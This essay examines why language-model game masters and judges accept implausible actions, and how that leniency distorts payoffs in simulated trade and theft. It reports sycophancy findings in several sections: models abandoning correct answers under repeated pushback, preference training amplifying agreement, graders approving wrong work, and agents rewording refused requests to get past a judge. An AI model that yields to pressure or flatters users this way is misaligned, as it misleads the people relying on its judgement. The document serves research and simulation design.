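*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict the next state of a game from its current state, its rules and an action. The test used 2,954 transitions from more than 76,000 recorded in 31 small games about everyday and scientific tasks. For each verb, the sample included up to ten actions that changed something and up to ten that changed nothing. GPT-4 wrote out either the whole new state or only what had changed. With rules written by a human expert, it predicted the direct effects of actions as follows.

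| What GPT-4 had to write | Correct when the action changes something | Correct when the action changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The whole new state | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| Only the differences | 68.4% | 90.2% |

The last column, which covers cases where nothing should have changed, is the closest measure here to refusing an action. Having GPT-4 write only the differences, rather than everything, cut its error rate on these cases from more than 22% to about 10%, though it also made GPT-4 worse at predicting real changes. Without the rules, accuracy on the same cases in the differences-only format fell from 90.2% to 84.6%.

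These results don't support the idea that models are always biased towards saying that something happens. GPT-4 missed real changes or got them wrong at least as often as it made mistakes in the unchanged cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, because predicting a change means getting the new values exactly right, including temperatures and other quantities that need arithmetic. But a general bias towards "yes" should have produced more errors in the unchanged cases.

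The task has a larger gap as a test of refereeing, because Wang and colleagues took every action from the game's own list of valid ones. None resembled taking a bazooka out of an empty bag, and no player wrote confidently that an action had already worked. A model could therefore do well on all 2,954 transitions and still accept an implausible action when a player insists on it.

The games also had effects that happen without further action, such as a cup filling under a running tap. When GPT-4 had to predict these together with the direct effects, its best score was 59.9% on transitions that changed something. Wang and colleagues point out that at this rate, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right is below 1%. Similarly, a referee that wrongly accepts only 5% of impossible actions has an 87% chance of accepting at least one in a run with 40 impossible attempts, if its errors are independent.

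Training can reduce this kind of error. *RLVR-World* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same collection of games, rewarding it for correct predictions. This improved accuracy over ordinary training on examples by 34.7 percentage points in the unchanged cases and 8.9 in the changed ones. The small model rivalled GPT-4 overall but remained behind on the changed cases. So a model doesn't have to be enormous to recognise that nothing happens, at least in games whose correct outcomes are available for training.

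More recently, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct wrong predictions as they occur. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, a language model predicts the result of an action in a text world so that an agent can reconsider before acting. In a preliminary test with Google's Gemma 4, the agent chose the right action less often with inaccurate predictions than with none. The system compares each prediction with the real outcome, turns mismatches into written rules and adds those rules to later prompts. This works because the text world supplies the real outcome after every action, whereas a simulated village usually has only the outcome that the game master writes.

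### Checking preconditions in a kitchen

The task closest in form to a plausibility check is deciding whether a cooking step can be performed in a given state. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a system to do this in *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*. They had GPT-4 write more than two thousand plans for preparing dishes, with the preconditions and effects of each step, and used these to train a small model, FLAN-T5, to name the preconditions of a new step. GPT-4 then compared those preconditions with a description of the kitchen, and the system classified the step as valid only if the description covered all of them.

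On 200 test cases, half valid and half invalid, the system was right 81.5% of the time. The balance is an advantage, because accepting everything would have scored only 50%. But Xie and colleagues don't report the two kinds of error separately. For a balanced set, the accuracy formula gives

$$1 - \frac{a+r}{2} = 0.815, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a + r = 0.37$$

The false acceptance rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 37%, a range that includes referees a game designer would treat very differently. At 0%, the system would block every impossible step, but also more than a third of the possible ones. At 37%, all its errors would be impossible steps that it let through.

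The correct answers also came from material GPT-4 generated, and people who checked 30 of the predicted preconditions found 77% of them reasonable. Still, a referee has to make the same decision about Dana's fish. The main difference is that nobody in the kitchen wants a particular answer, and the system doesn't have to continue a story.

### Judges that approve wrong answers

Developers often use one language model to grade another's output. Much like a referee, the grader reads a confident piece of text and has to approve or reject it. Several studies have found that graders approve too much.

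*Judging the Judges* (2024) separates a grader's skill from its habit when skill runs out. It assumes that a grader reaches the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise simply answers "correct" with probability $P_+$. A $P_+$ above one half means that the grader leans towards approval. In this model the two error rates are

$$a = (1-P_c)\,P_+, \qquad r = (1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

The first two columns of figures below are the study's estimates, and the last two follow from these formulas.

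| Grader | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Implied false acceptance | Implied false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 23% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | under 1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

GPT-4 let through far fewer wrong answers than Llama 2 70B, mainly because it could more often tell whether an answer was right. When it couldn't, it still tended to approve. JudgeLM, a small model trained for grading, strongly tended to reject in such cases, so language models don't inevitably lean towards approval. But it also rejected about a quarter of the correct answers, which would make it a frustrating referee for players.

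Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured how often language models accept valid and invalid work on a harder task. Fourteen models judged feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had marked the feedback from six of the writing models as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but also more than 75% of the invalid feedback.

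Accuracy would have almost completely hidden how often judges approve invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approves 96% of the valid feedback and catches 25% of the invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time, while one that approves everything is right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but anyone choosing a judge by accuracy would have rejected it. It recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest figure of the fourteen judges, so its accuracy comes to about 82%.

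Adding more judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all fourteen caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting an item whenever at least four judges objected, which caught 30.9% while approving 95.5% of the valid items. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past every judge. A game designer who asks several models to vote on each attempt should therefore expect them to miss many of the same implausible actions.

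We can't assume the 75% applies to game masters. Deciding whether advice about a faulty program is right takes reasoning, and many of the judges' errors may reflect the difficulty of the code. Checking a short inventory for a bazooka is much easier. But about a fifth of the invalid items referred to parts of the program that didn't exist, much like a player reaching for an object that isn't there. Jain and colleagues don't say how often the judges caught those.

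The two studies suggest that models are lenient mostly when they can't tell whether an answer is correct. If so, a referee's false acceptance rate will depend heavily on how clearly its prompt states the relevant facts. This is an inference from grading, and some direct evidence counts against it. In Góngora and colleagues' riddle, the prompt contained the right answer, but the game master still accepted wrong answers from two players.

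### Does the problem fade with better models?

The comparison between GPT-4 and Llama 2 suggests that it does, and so does a study of story outcomes. Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2025), in *CoRE*, asked models whether a character had achieved a goal, sometimes with part of the story missing. In one story, a child who is afraid of monsters gets a "magic" blanket from his father, and the model has to decide whether he slept well. When given less of the story, larger models such as GPT-4o were more cautious. A referee needs the same caution when its record doesn't settle whether an attempt worked. But the person asking about the child had no stake in the answer, whereas a player usually wants their action to succeed.

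Other results give less reason to expect better models to solve the problem. Jain and colleagues found that some models people rated highly in general conversation were poor at catching mistakes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested models for twelve biases in which an irrelevant feature of an answer sways the verdict. Even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. However, these judges were choosing between answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025.

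People who build games with these models also complain of leniency. In *OpenClaw and IF*, an undated thread on an interactive fiction forum, one developer writes that a language model "tends to be an overly favorable GM" with a poor understanding of the world state. The developer had stored a full written description of the world in a searchable database, but says the model still failed once the world became too large. This is an experienced user's impression, and the developer doesn't count rulings or name the model that failed. Still, it suggests that a short test with a tidy inventory may overstate how well a referee would manage a large world for hundreds of turns.

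A search in December 2026 found no test that reports both error rates for a game master running on one of that year's leading models. The closest is the 2026 study of Call of Cthulhu referees, but its 9% figure for skipped dice rolls covers risky attempts that might have succeeded anyway, so it doesn't measure how often a referee permits the impossible. Current models probably refuse an obviously implausible item, such as a bazooka, much more reliably than the chatbots of 2023 did, but nobody has published numbers that would confirm this. It is harder to guess how they treat a false claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts.

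A researcher who needs the figure for a particular simulation can estimate it by labelling a sample of rulings by hand. Jain and colleagues used a similar method to correct their judges' totals. If a referee accepts a share $A$ of all attempts, then

$$A = v(1-r) + (1-v)a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{A-a}{1-r-a}$$

Suppose the referee accepts 95% of 1,000 attempts, and the labelled sample shows that it accepts 60% of impossible attempts ($a = 0.6$) and refuses 2% of possible ones ($r = 0.02$). Then about 92% of the attempts were possible ($v \approx 0.92$), so roughly 79 were impossible, and 47 of those became events. Jain and colleagues used a calculation of this kind to reduce the largest error in their estimates to 1.2%. No verdict in their task affected another, so correcting the total was enough. In a simulation, the other agents have already traded, argued and planned on the basis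 of those 47 events, and correcting the total can't show what they would have done otherwise.

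## Where the leniency comes from

How to fix a lenient game master depends on why it is lenient. If it accepts Dana's imaginary fish because its records don't show what Dana owns, better records will solve the problem. But if the cause is that its developer trained it to agree with people, a better prompt probably won't stop it, and the designer may need a different model or a check in code. Some leniency is deliberate, as in Bicking's instruction that simple actions should always succeed, but leniency also appears when the game master is instructed to rule strictly.

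Researchers have barely studied why language-model game masters are lenient. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a person, or a script simulating one, asks a chatbot about facts, puzzles or opinions and then disputes the answer. Applying those results here means assuming that game masters behave like those chatbots, which is safer for some explanations than for others.

### Continuing the text

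A language model is first trained to predict the next words in an enormous collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. On this explanation, a game master accepts Dana's sale without judging it, because the easiest way to continue text that asserts a success is to treat the success as real.

But Sanghrajka and Young (2022), in *Evaluating Reader Comprehension of Plan-Based Stories Containing Failed Actions*, note that characters in stories often attempt things that don't work, and that writers use these failures to build suspense. In *Die Hard*, the villain tries to shoot a detective with a gun that the detective has already unloaded. Sanghrajka and Young study a story-planning program that produces such scenes by giving each action two sets of preconditions, one for what the character must believe and one for what must be true. If only the beliefs are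 in place, the character tries and fails. In one of the program's stories, a prisoner called Dolores takes a gun and tries to shoot the lock of her cell. The gun turns out to be empty, so she loads it, shoots the lock and escapes.

A model trained on many such stories has plenty of examples of how a search for a missing bazooka might go wrong, so text continuation alone should produce a mixture of successes and failures. A narrower explanation is still plausible. Text continuation may make a model lenient mainly towards attempts that players write as accomplished facts, which is the problem Bicking's rewriting step addresses, because stories usually signal a failure in the wording. In the text about Dolores, she "attempts to shoot" the lock, whereas "Dolores shoots the lock" would lead most readers to expect a broken lock.

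Model-written stories also go well more often than human ones. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, collected 819 film synopses and had GPT-4 write a matching plot for each. Trained annotators classified a sample of 440 narratives. Two kinds of plot that end badly, a steady fall and a fall broken by a temporary rise, made up 23.9% of the human synopses but only 3.0% of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 had reproduced the patterns of human films, the shares should have been closer. Tian and colleagues suggest that later training pushed the model towards positive, helpful text, though they didn't test this. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters in model-written science fiction also got on better with each other than those in human-written science fiction.

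However, a story can end happily even if some of the hero's attempts fail. In more than half of GPT-4's plots, the hero got into trouble and out again. A game master with the same tendency might let a thief fail on the third turn and succeed by the tenth.

An experimenter could test this explanation by giving the same impossible actions to a base model and its finished version, wording each action once as an accomplished fact and once as an attempt. If text continuation causes the leniency, the base model should already be lenient, and the wording should make a large difference to both models.

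### Training that rewards agreement

After pretraining, developers usually train the model in two more steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, with one marked as better. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer agreement to correction, the reward model will learn that preference, and training will pass it on to the language model as sycophancy.

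Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how large the effect should be. Suppose that before preference training, the model agrees with a user's mistaken claim with probability $p$. If $r$ is the reward for a reply and $\beta$ is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing replies and $m_0$ the same average over correcting ones. After ideal training, the probability of agreement is

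$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

If $m_1$ is three times $m_0$, a model that agreed 20% of the time before preference training will agree 43% of the time afterwards, while one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 3%. Preference training should therefore do little damage where the model almost always gave the same answer, and much more where its answers were split.

Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models give higher scores to agreement. For each question, which included a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

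Two studies of openly published models differ on how much preference training matters. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small models after each stage of training. After fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Even the base models gave up correct answers under pressure in 59 to 78% of cases.

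*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect in one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B, which gave up correct answers in 12% of challenges after fine-tuning and in 32% after preference training. The researchers then repeated the preference training with only the main portion of the data. The rate was 35% with the original labels and 0.6% when the labels were swapped so that the worse answer in each pair counted as the better one.

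This is strong evidence that preference training can cause sycophancy, but human approval had little to do with it in this case. In that portion of the data, the developers labelled every answer from a large Qwen model as better than every answer from a tiny one, without comparing them. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic, and OLMo learned this tendency even though the data contained no visible examples of a model giving in.

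Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues used questions that every model had answered correctly and short challenges such as "Are you sure?". Yang, Zehr and colleagues used mathematical and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, and OLMo already gave way to these about 60% of the time before preference training. Human approval may also have an indirect effect, because larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Either way, the designer of a game master starts with a model that already tends to give way.

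### A character is not a user

Most sycophancy experiments measure agreement with the person talking to the model, who in AI Dungeon is the player. In a simulated society, the attempted action comes from Dana, a character run by another program, and reaches the game master as one line in a description of the scene. The game master may therefore have no reason to please Dana.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulation or deception. This may not explain why game masters let theft and persuasion succeed, because approving of an action is different from ruling that it worked. A model could tell Ravi that he was wrong to take the purse and still rule that he got away with it.

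An experiment in *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) comes closer to refereeing. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and then saw an argument for a different answer, either as a reply from the user or in a side-by-side comparison that the model judged. The models accepted the new answer 56.1% of the time from a user and 43.6% as judges. Many of these changes were improvements, because about half of the original answers were wrong. But Llama 3.3, the easiest model to persuade in the CriticaLLM experiment, abandoned correct answers 80.3% of the time in conversation and 43.4% as a judge. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, was easier to persuade as a judge.

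For most models, then, acting as a judge reduces deference but leaves much of it. Models also defer to each other. On the benchmark in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), all eleven models tested conformed to their peers. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports, however, that the claimed source of an opinion matters a great deal, and that models follow human experts more readily than they follow other language models. Models are therefore likely to show some of this deference to simulated agents, but nobody has measured how much.

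A direct test would keep the theft the same and change whom the game master is addressing. A sycophantic game master should favour the thief if Ravi's player is the user, and the victim if Dana's player is. A game master that merely continues the text should rule the same way in both cases.

### Giving way to repetition

The AI Dungeon player got the bazooka by asking again. Repeated requests may have made the model more lenient, or the player may just have gotten lucky, because each ruling is a new sample. The first explanation holds only if the chance of acceptance rises from one request to the next.

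Small and older models give way easily when challenged. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters replaced correct trivia answers with wrong ones 41.8% and 43.1% of the time after a single challenge. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.5% to a low of 19.1% as a script sent it "You are wrong" nine times in a row.

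For current models, the first push matters much more than later ones. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from different companies with their reasoning modes switched off. After the model's first answer, a scripted user pushed a wrong answer or a debatable position three times. By the end, the models had adopted it in 13.2% of conversations. In 84.0% of those conversations, the model first gave way at the first push, in 9.3% at the second and in 6.6% at the third. If each push had been equally likely to work, regardless of what came before, the shares would have been about 35%, 33% and 32%. Simply repeating the claim worked slightly more often (15.0%) than adding bad arguments (12.9%) or emotional appeals (13.2%).

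These figures suggest that an agent gains less from repeating a refused request word for word than it would from independent tries. The estimates for CriticaLLM's judge assumed independent tries, so they are probably too high for plain repetition. An agent that rewords its request may do better, since rewording was the most effective approach against that judge.

Changing a ruling under pressure can also be right, for example when the game master has wrongly denied that Sir Lukas owns a quill. Suppose a referee is right with probability $A$, abandons right rulings at rate $c$ when challenged, and corrects wrong ones at rate $k$. Challenges improve its accuracy only if

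$$(1-A)\,k > A\,c$$

Aamir and Bin Adil's models corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers, so challenging them would improve their accuracy only if less than about a quarter of their initial answers were right. Challenges work better when models have more room to think. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found that challenges didn't help Qwen3-4B when its replies were limited to 96 tokens (word fragments). With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

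An experimenter can separate persistence from luck by resubmitting a refused attempt to two copies of the game master, one with the earlier exchange in its context and one without. If both accept equally often, the player was lucky. If the copy with the earlier exchange accepts more often, repetition itself has an effect.

### Nothing to check the claim against

A referee has no grounds for refusing a player's bazooka if its prompt doesn't include the player's inventory. Such gaps are likely in long games, because the full history is too long to include in every prompt. CriticaLLM's narrator receives only summaries and recent play, so its prompt could easily omit that somebody smashed a chair an hour earlier. To prevent this, Berlaimont and colleagues attach notes about past events to squares on the map, and the program adds them to the prompt when a player comes near.

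The experiment by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gives good evidence that models yield when they can't check a claim:

| What the user pushed | Adopted by the last turn |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about an easily checked fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that one clue disproves | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that takes 4 to 16 clues to disprove | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
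| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

On the harder puzzles, the models accepted a wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and in 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. When the researchers ran two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at maximum reasoning, both solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never accepted a wrong answer to one. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore distinguishes agreeing to avoid conflict from deferring to someone who may know better.

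Checking a short inventory for a bazooka is like checking an easy fact. If no program keeps count, working out from the story whether Dana still has any fish after forty trades is more like solving a hard puzzle. If the comparison holds, a referee should become more lenient as the history grows, which would fit the forum developer's complaint about large worlds.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation. In Góngora and colleagues' demonstration, Gemini had the player's inventory in its prompt and still accepted the bazooka. The model may have treated the list as incomplete. In the formal definition of a world state, anything not listed is false (the closed-world assumption), but in a story a character can produce a handkerchief that nobody has mentioned. Adding "The player has nothing else" to the prompt would test this. If the model then refuses, the problem was an unclear record.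 If it still accepts, the cause is more likely to be its training or the wording of the attempt.

### Models that lean towards "no"

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models and found that they leaned towards answering "no", whether or not "no" meant agreement. If the models had a general habit of agreeing, they should have answered "yes" too often. In English, turning a neutral choice between two options into a yes-or-no question increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203%, depending on the model.

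*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found a preference for "no" on plain questions in every combination of model and language, averaging 11 percentage points. It also found an 8-point pull towards whichever option the question named, which fits the text-continuation explanation. However, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which ran 1.35 million trials with ten leading models, concluded that such biases are widespread but differ in kind from model to model.

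These results count against the idea that models accept everything by default. They don't refute sycophancy, because the questions generally came without a user who wanted a particular answer. They also matter for separate judges, because a model that tends to answer "no" will be too strict if the prompt asks whether an action is possible, and too lenient if it asks whether the action is impossible. A designer can check for this bias by asking both questions about the same attempts.

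Even a refusal may be unclear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that some models do reject users' false statements, but often indirectly or with mixed signals. This ambiguity matters more in a simulation than in a conversation, because an event statement that half-denies a player's bazooka becomes part of the record for the next ruling.

### Established causes and conjectures

Missing information is the best-supported cause of yielding in current models, and the one designers can do the most about. They can put the relevant facts in the prompt, state that the list is complete and let the model reason. Training is also an established cause of agreement with users, as the swapped labels showed. It is much less certain that human approval is the main source of that agreement, and its extension to simulated agents is still conjecture. Repetition clearly makes small and older models more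 likely to yield, but current models seldom yield later if they resist the first challenge. The text-continuation explanation is the most speculative, because nobody seems to have compared a base model with its finished version as referees.

A better record will help least with theft and persuasion, where the facts often don't determine the right ruling. The personal choices in the experiment by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues are the nearest comparison, since they also had no correct answer. Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's choice in 38.6% of conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 99.5%. Maximum reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 44.2% to 25.2% but left GPT-5.6 Luna's at about 90%. If rulings on theft vary as much between models, the acceptance probability $s$ may depend more on which model the researcher chooses than on anything in the simulated market.

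## What leniency does to the payoffs of trade, persuasion and theft

If changing the model can change $s$, it can also change what a test of cooperation measures, because $s$ largely determines how much a player gains by stealing. Game theorists normally specify in advance each player's payoff for every combination of choices. Vezhnevets and colleagues consider it a strength of simulations like Concordia that researchers can skip this step. Skipping it helps when nobody knows how people's choices combine in a real market. But the game master's rulings then determine the payoffs, so a lenient game master can change the game without anyone intending it.

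A small example makes the effect easy to calculate. Its numbers are only an illustration and don't come from any experiment.

### One market, three possible games

Dana and Ravi each choose whether to trade honestly or to steal. If both trade, each gets 3. If one steals from an honest partner and the game master accepts the theft, the thief gets 5 and the victim 0. If the game master refuses it, the victim keeps goods worth 2 and the thief ends up with 1, having wasted time and annoyed a neighbour. If both steal, each gets 1.5. The game master accepts a theft from an honest partner with probability $s$, so on average

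$$\text{thief} = 5s + 1(1-s) = 1 + 4s, \qquad \text{victim} = 0s + 2(1-s) = 2 - 2s$$

Dana's average payoffs are therefore:

| | Ravi trades | Ravi steals |
|---|---|---|
| Dana trades | 3 | $2 - 2s$ |
| Dana steals | $1 + 4s$ | 1.5 |

A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If Ravi trades, Dana does better by trading when $3 > 1 + 4s$, which means $s < 0.5$. If Ravi steals, Dana does better by trading when $2 - 2s > 1.5$, which means $s < 0.25$. Ravi faces the same payoffs.

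When $s$ is below 0.25, honest trade is the best reply to whatever the other player does. Dana should therefore trade even without trusting Ravi or caring about him. A test with these payoffs can show whether an agent understands its own interests, but it can't distinguish a cooperative agent from a selfish one that understands the payoffs.

Between 0.25 and 0.5 the game is a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player whose partner defects would have done better to defect too. Honest trade is now the best reply to honest trade, and theft is the best reply to theft, so the right choice depends on what Dana expects. If Dana thinks that Ravi will trade with probability $q$, trading pays more when

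$$q > \frac{2s - 0.5}{1.5 - 2s}$$

At $s = 0.3$, Dana should trade if there is at least an 11% chance that Ravi will. The chance must be at least 43% at $s = 0.4$ and 67% at $s = 0.45$. Players therefore need more trust in each other to trade as the referee becomes more lenient, even before the game becomes a different type.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the game master accepts a theft with probability above 0.5. Each player does better by stealing, whatever the other does, but if both steal, each gets 1.5 instead of the 3 they would get if both were honest. At a probability of 0.8, a player who steals from an honest partner gets 4.2 and the partner gets 0.4.

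Each of these games is worth studying. A prisoner's dilemma tests whether agents cooperate against their immediate interests, and it is the right test if thieves in the modelled market really do succeed 80% of the time. But the same result can mean different things in different games. Suppose an agent trades honestly in 70% of rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma this is remarkable restraint, while at $s = 0.1$ it means the agent mistakenly lowered its own expected payoff in 30% of rounds. The transcript may look much the same in both cases, so a researcher who doesn't know $s$ can't tell which description fits.

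### Refused thefts and refused trades

The thresholds depend on what happens to a thief whose attempt fails. If a refused thief gets $f$ instead of 1, stealing from an honest partner pays when

$$s > \frac{3 - f}{5 - f}$$

With a harsher penalty ($f = 0$), the prisoner's dilemma begins at 0.6. If the game master only rules that the attempt failed, and the thief keeps goods worth 2, it begins at one third. Many language-model referees, including CriticaLLM's judge, treat failure this mildly. A referee can therefore make theft attractive without accepting many attempts, by not penalizing the ones that fail.

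Wrongly refused trades have a similar effect. Suppose the referee blocks an honest trade with probability $h$ and both players then keep the goods worth 2 that they came with. Mutual trade is now worth $3(1-h) + 2h = 3 - h$, and stealing from an honest partner pays when

$$s > \frac{2 - h}{4}$$

The lower threshold stays at 0.25 because it concerns a partner who steals, in which case no trade takes place. The range between the two thresholds, where the game is a stag hunt, narrows as $h$ rises.

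Adding a stricter judge can therefore fail to help if it also blocks honest trades. Suppose a narrator accepts 60% of thefts and every honest trade, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The designer adds a separate judge that lowers $s$, the share of thefts accepted, to 0.4. If the judge blocks 10% of honest trades, the threshold is 0.475 and the game becomes the intended stag hunt. If it blocks half of them, the threshold is 0.375. Honest trade is then worth 2.5 and theft 2.6, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and players gain less from trading than they did before the judge was added.

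If Dana sells twelve barrels of fish that don't exist and the referee accepts the sale, Dana collects the money and gives up nothing, which might be worth 3.5. If the referee refuses, Dana gets 0 for the round. Inventing the fish therefore beats an honest trade worth 3 only if the referee accepts it more than 6 times in 7 ($3/3.5$). CriticaLLM's judges fell far short of that rate with doors and keys, but a referee with no record of Dana's stock might reach it.

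A theft leaves a victim, but after the sale of the imaginary fish, Dana and Ravi both seem better off. A researcher who measures cooperation by counting completed deals would count the sale as a success. Sales like this could make a society look more cooperative as its game master gets worse.

### Trying again, and getting away with it

Free retries can change the game too. If Mara has an independent 20% chance of persuading the village elder each time she speaks, five speeches give her $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. The same arithmetic turns a fairly strict ruling on theft into a lenient one:

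| Tries allowed | Chance that a theft succeeds, at 20% per try | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Honest trade is always best |
| 2 | 36% | Stag hunt |
| 3 | 49% | Stag hunt |
| 4 | 59% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 67% | Prisoner's dilemma |

The table assumes that the thief is penalized only if every attempt fails. It also assumes that attempts are independent, which is probably more accurate for an agent that rewords each attempt than for one that repeats itself. A designer can remove most of the problem by allowing one attempt per turn or by penalizing each refused attempt.

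Even where theft always succeeds, honest trade can survive if the same players keep meeting and victims can retaliate. Suppose there is another round with probability $\delta$, the victim learns of a theft with probability $d$, and after a discovered theft both players steal from each other for good. One theft gains the thief $4s - 2$. If discovered, it costs 1.5 in every later round, and the expected number of later rounds is $\delta/(1-\delta)$. Honest trade holds up as long as

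$$4s - 2 \le 1.5\, d\, \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

With $s = 1$ and $\delta = 0.8$, victims need to discover at least one theft in three. If the game master tends to write that nobody noticed, $d$ may fall below one third. Agents would then have little reason to stay honest, and victims would seem unusually forgiving because they didn't know about most of the thefts.

### When the game master answers for someone else

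Mara's 67% comes from treating persuasion as a contest between her and the game master. If the game master answers for the elder, a test of Mara's persuasiveness measures how readily the game master grants her wish, not how likely the elder's agent would be to agree. Improving the game master's judgement wouldn't make the two numbers the same, because it would still be guessing at another agent's decision.

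Suppose $s = 0.6$ in the trading game, so that both players would choose to steal and get 1.5 each. Dana writes that a moving speech persuades Ravi to put his goods on the counter in good faith, and the game master accepts this as an event. Ravi is now committed to honest trade, whatever his agent would have chosen. Dana's best reply is to rob him, which gives Dana 3.4 on average and leaves Ravi with 0.8. In the log, Ravi appears trusting and Dana appears persuasive and treacherous, even though Ravi's agent never decided to trust anyone.

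At $s = 0.4$ the same event has a better outcome, because once Ravi is committed to trading, Dana does best to trade too, and each gets 3. The game master removed the risk from this stag hunt by making one player's choice, but a researcher might mistakenly report that the agents had learned to trust each other.

The game master can restore the elder's choice by passing Mara's actual words to the elder's agent and letting the reply decide whether the elder agrees. Mara can still come back four more times, but the elder now remembers the earlier speeches and may get tired of them. Concordia already supports this through what Vezhnevets and colleagues describe as nested games, in which the main game master hands control to a second one until the second one finishes. A conversation component in the library's examples uses this method to let agents talk to each other. It can also include minor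 characters who have no agent of their own, but a model still has to supply their answers.

### Agents that don't calculate

All these thresholds assume players who choose the action with the highest payoff. Vezhnevets and colleagues stress that Concordia's agents, by contrast, have no utility function, meaning no numerical measure of what they want. Each agent decides what to do by asking what a person like itself would do in a situation like this. An agent with the life history of an honest fishmonger may therefore keep trading honestly at $s = 0.9$, and one playing a pickpocket may steal at $s = 0.1$.

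This is a good reason not to predict a sudden collapse of cooperation when $s$ passes 0.5. It doesn't protect the scores, however. If an agent steals in a share $t$ of its dealings with honest partners, its average payoff is

$$3(1-t) + (1+4s)t = 3 + (4s - 2)t$$

Each theft lowers the agent's score when $s$ is below 0.5 and raises it when $s$ is above 0.5. In a test that ranks agents by what they earn, stealing therefore starts to help an agent's rank once $s$ passes 0.5, even if no agent has changed its behaviour.

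### What the Concordia Contest can tell us

In the 2024 Concordia Contest, 25 teams entered agents built on the same small model, and the agents were ranked by their individual returns. According to Smith and colleagues, the organisers designed the environments so that an agent had to cooperate skilfully to do well for itself. Defection could help an agent in the short term but usually lowered its own results, so the organisers could treat individual returns as a measure of cooperation. The corresponding condition in the trading game is that $s$ stays below 0.5.

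The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest results theoretically possible in each scenario. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Persuasion was the ability that best distinguished the top agents from that baseline, and the lowest scorers were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

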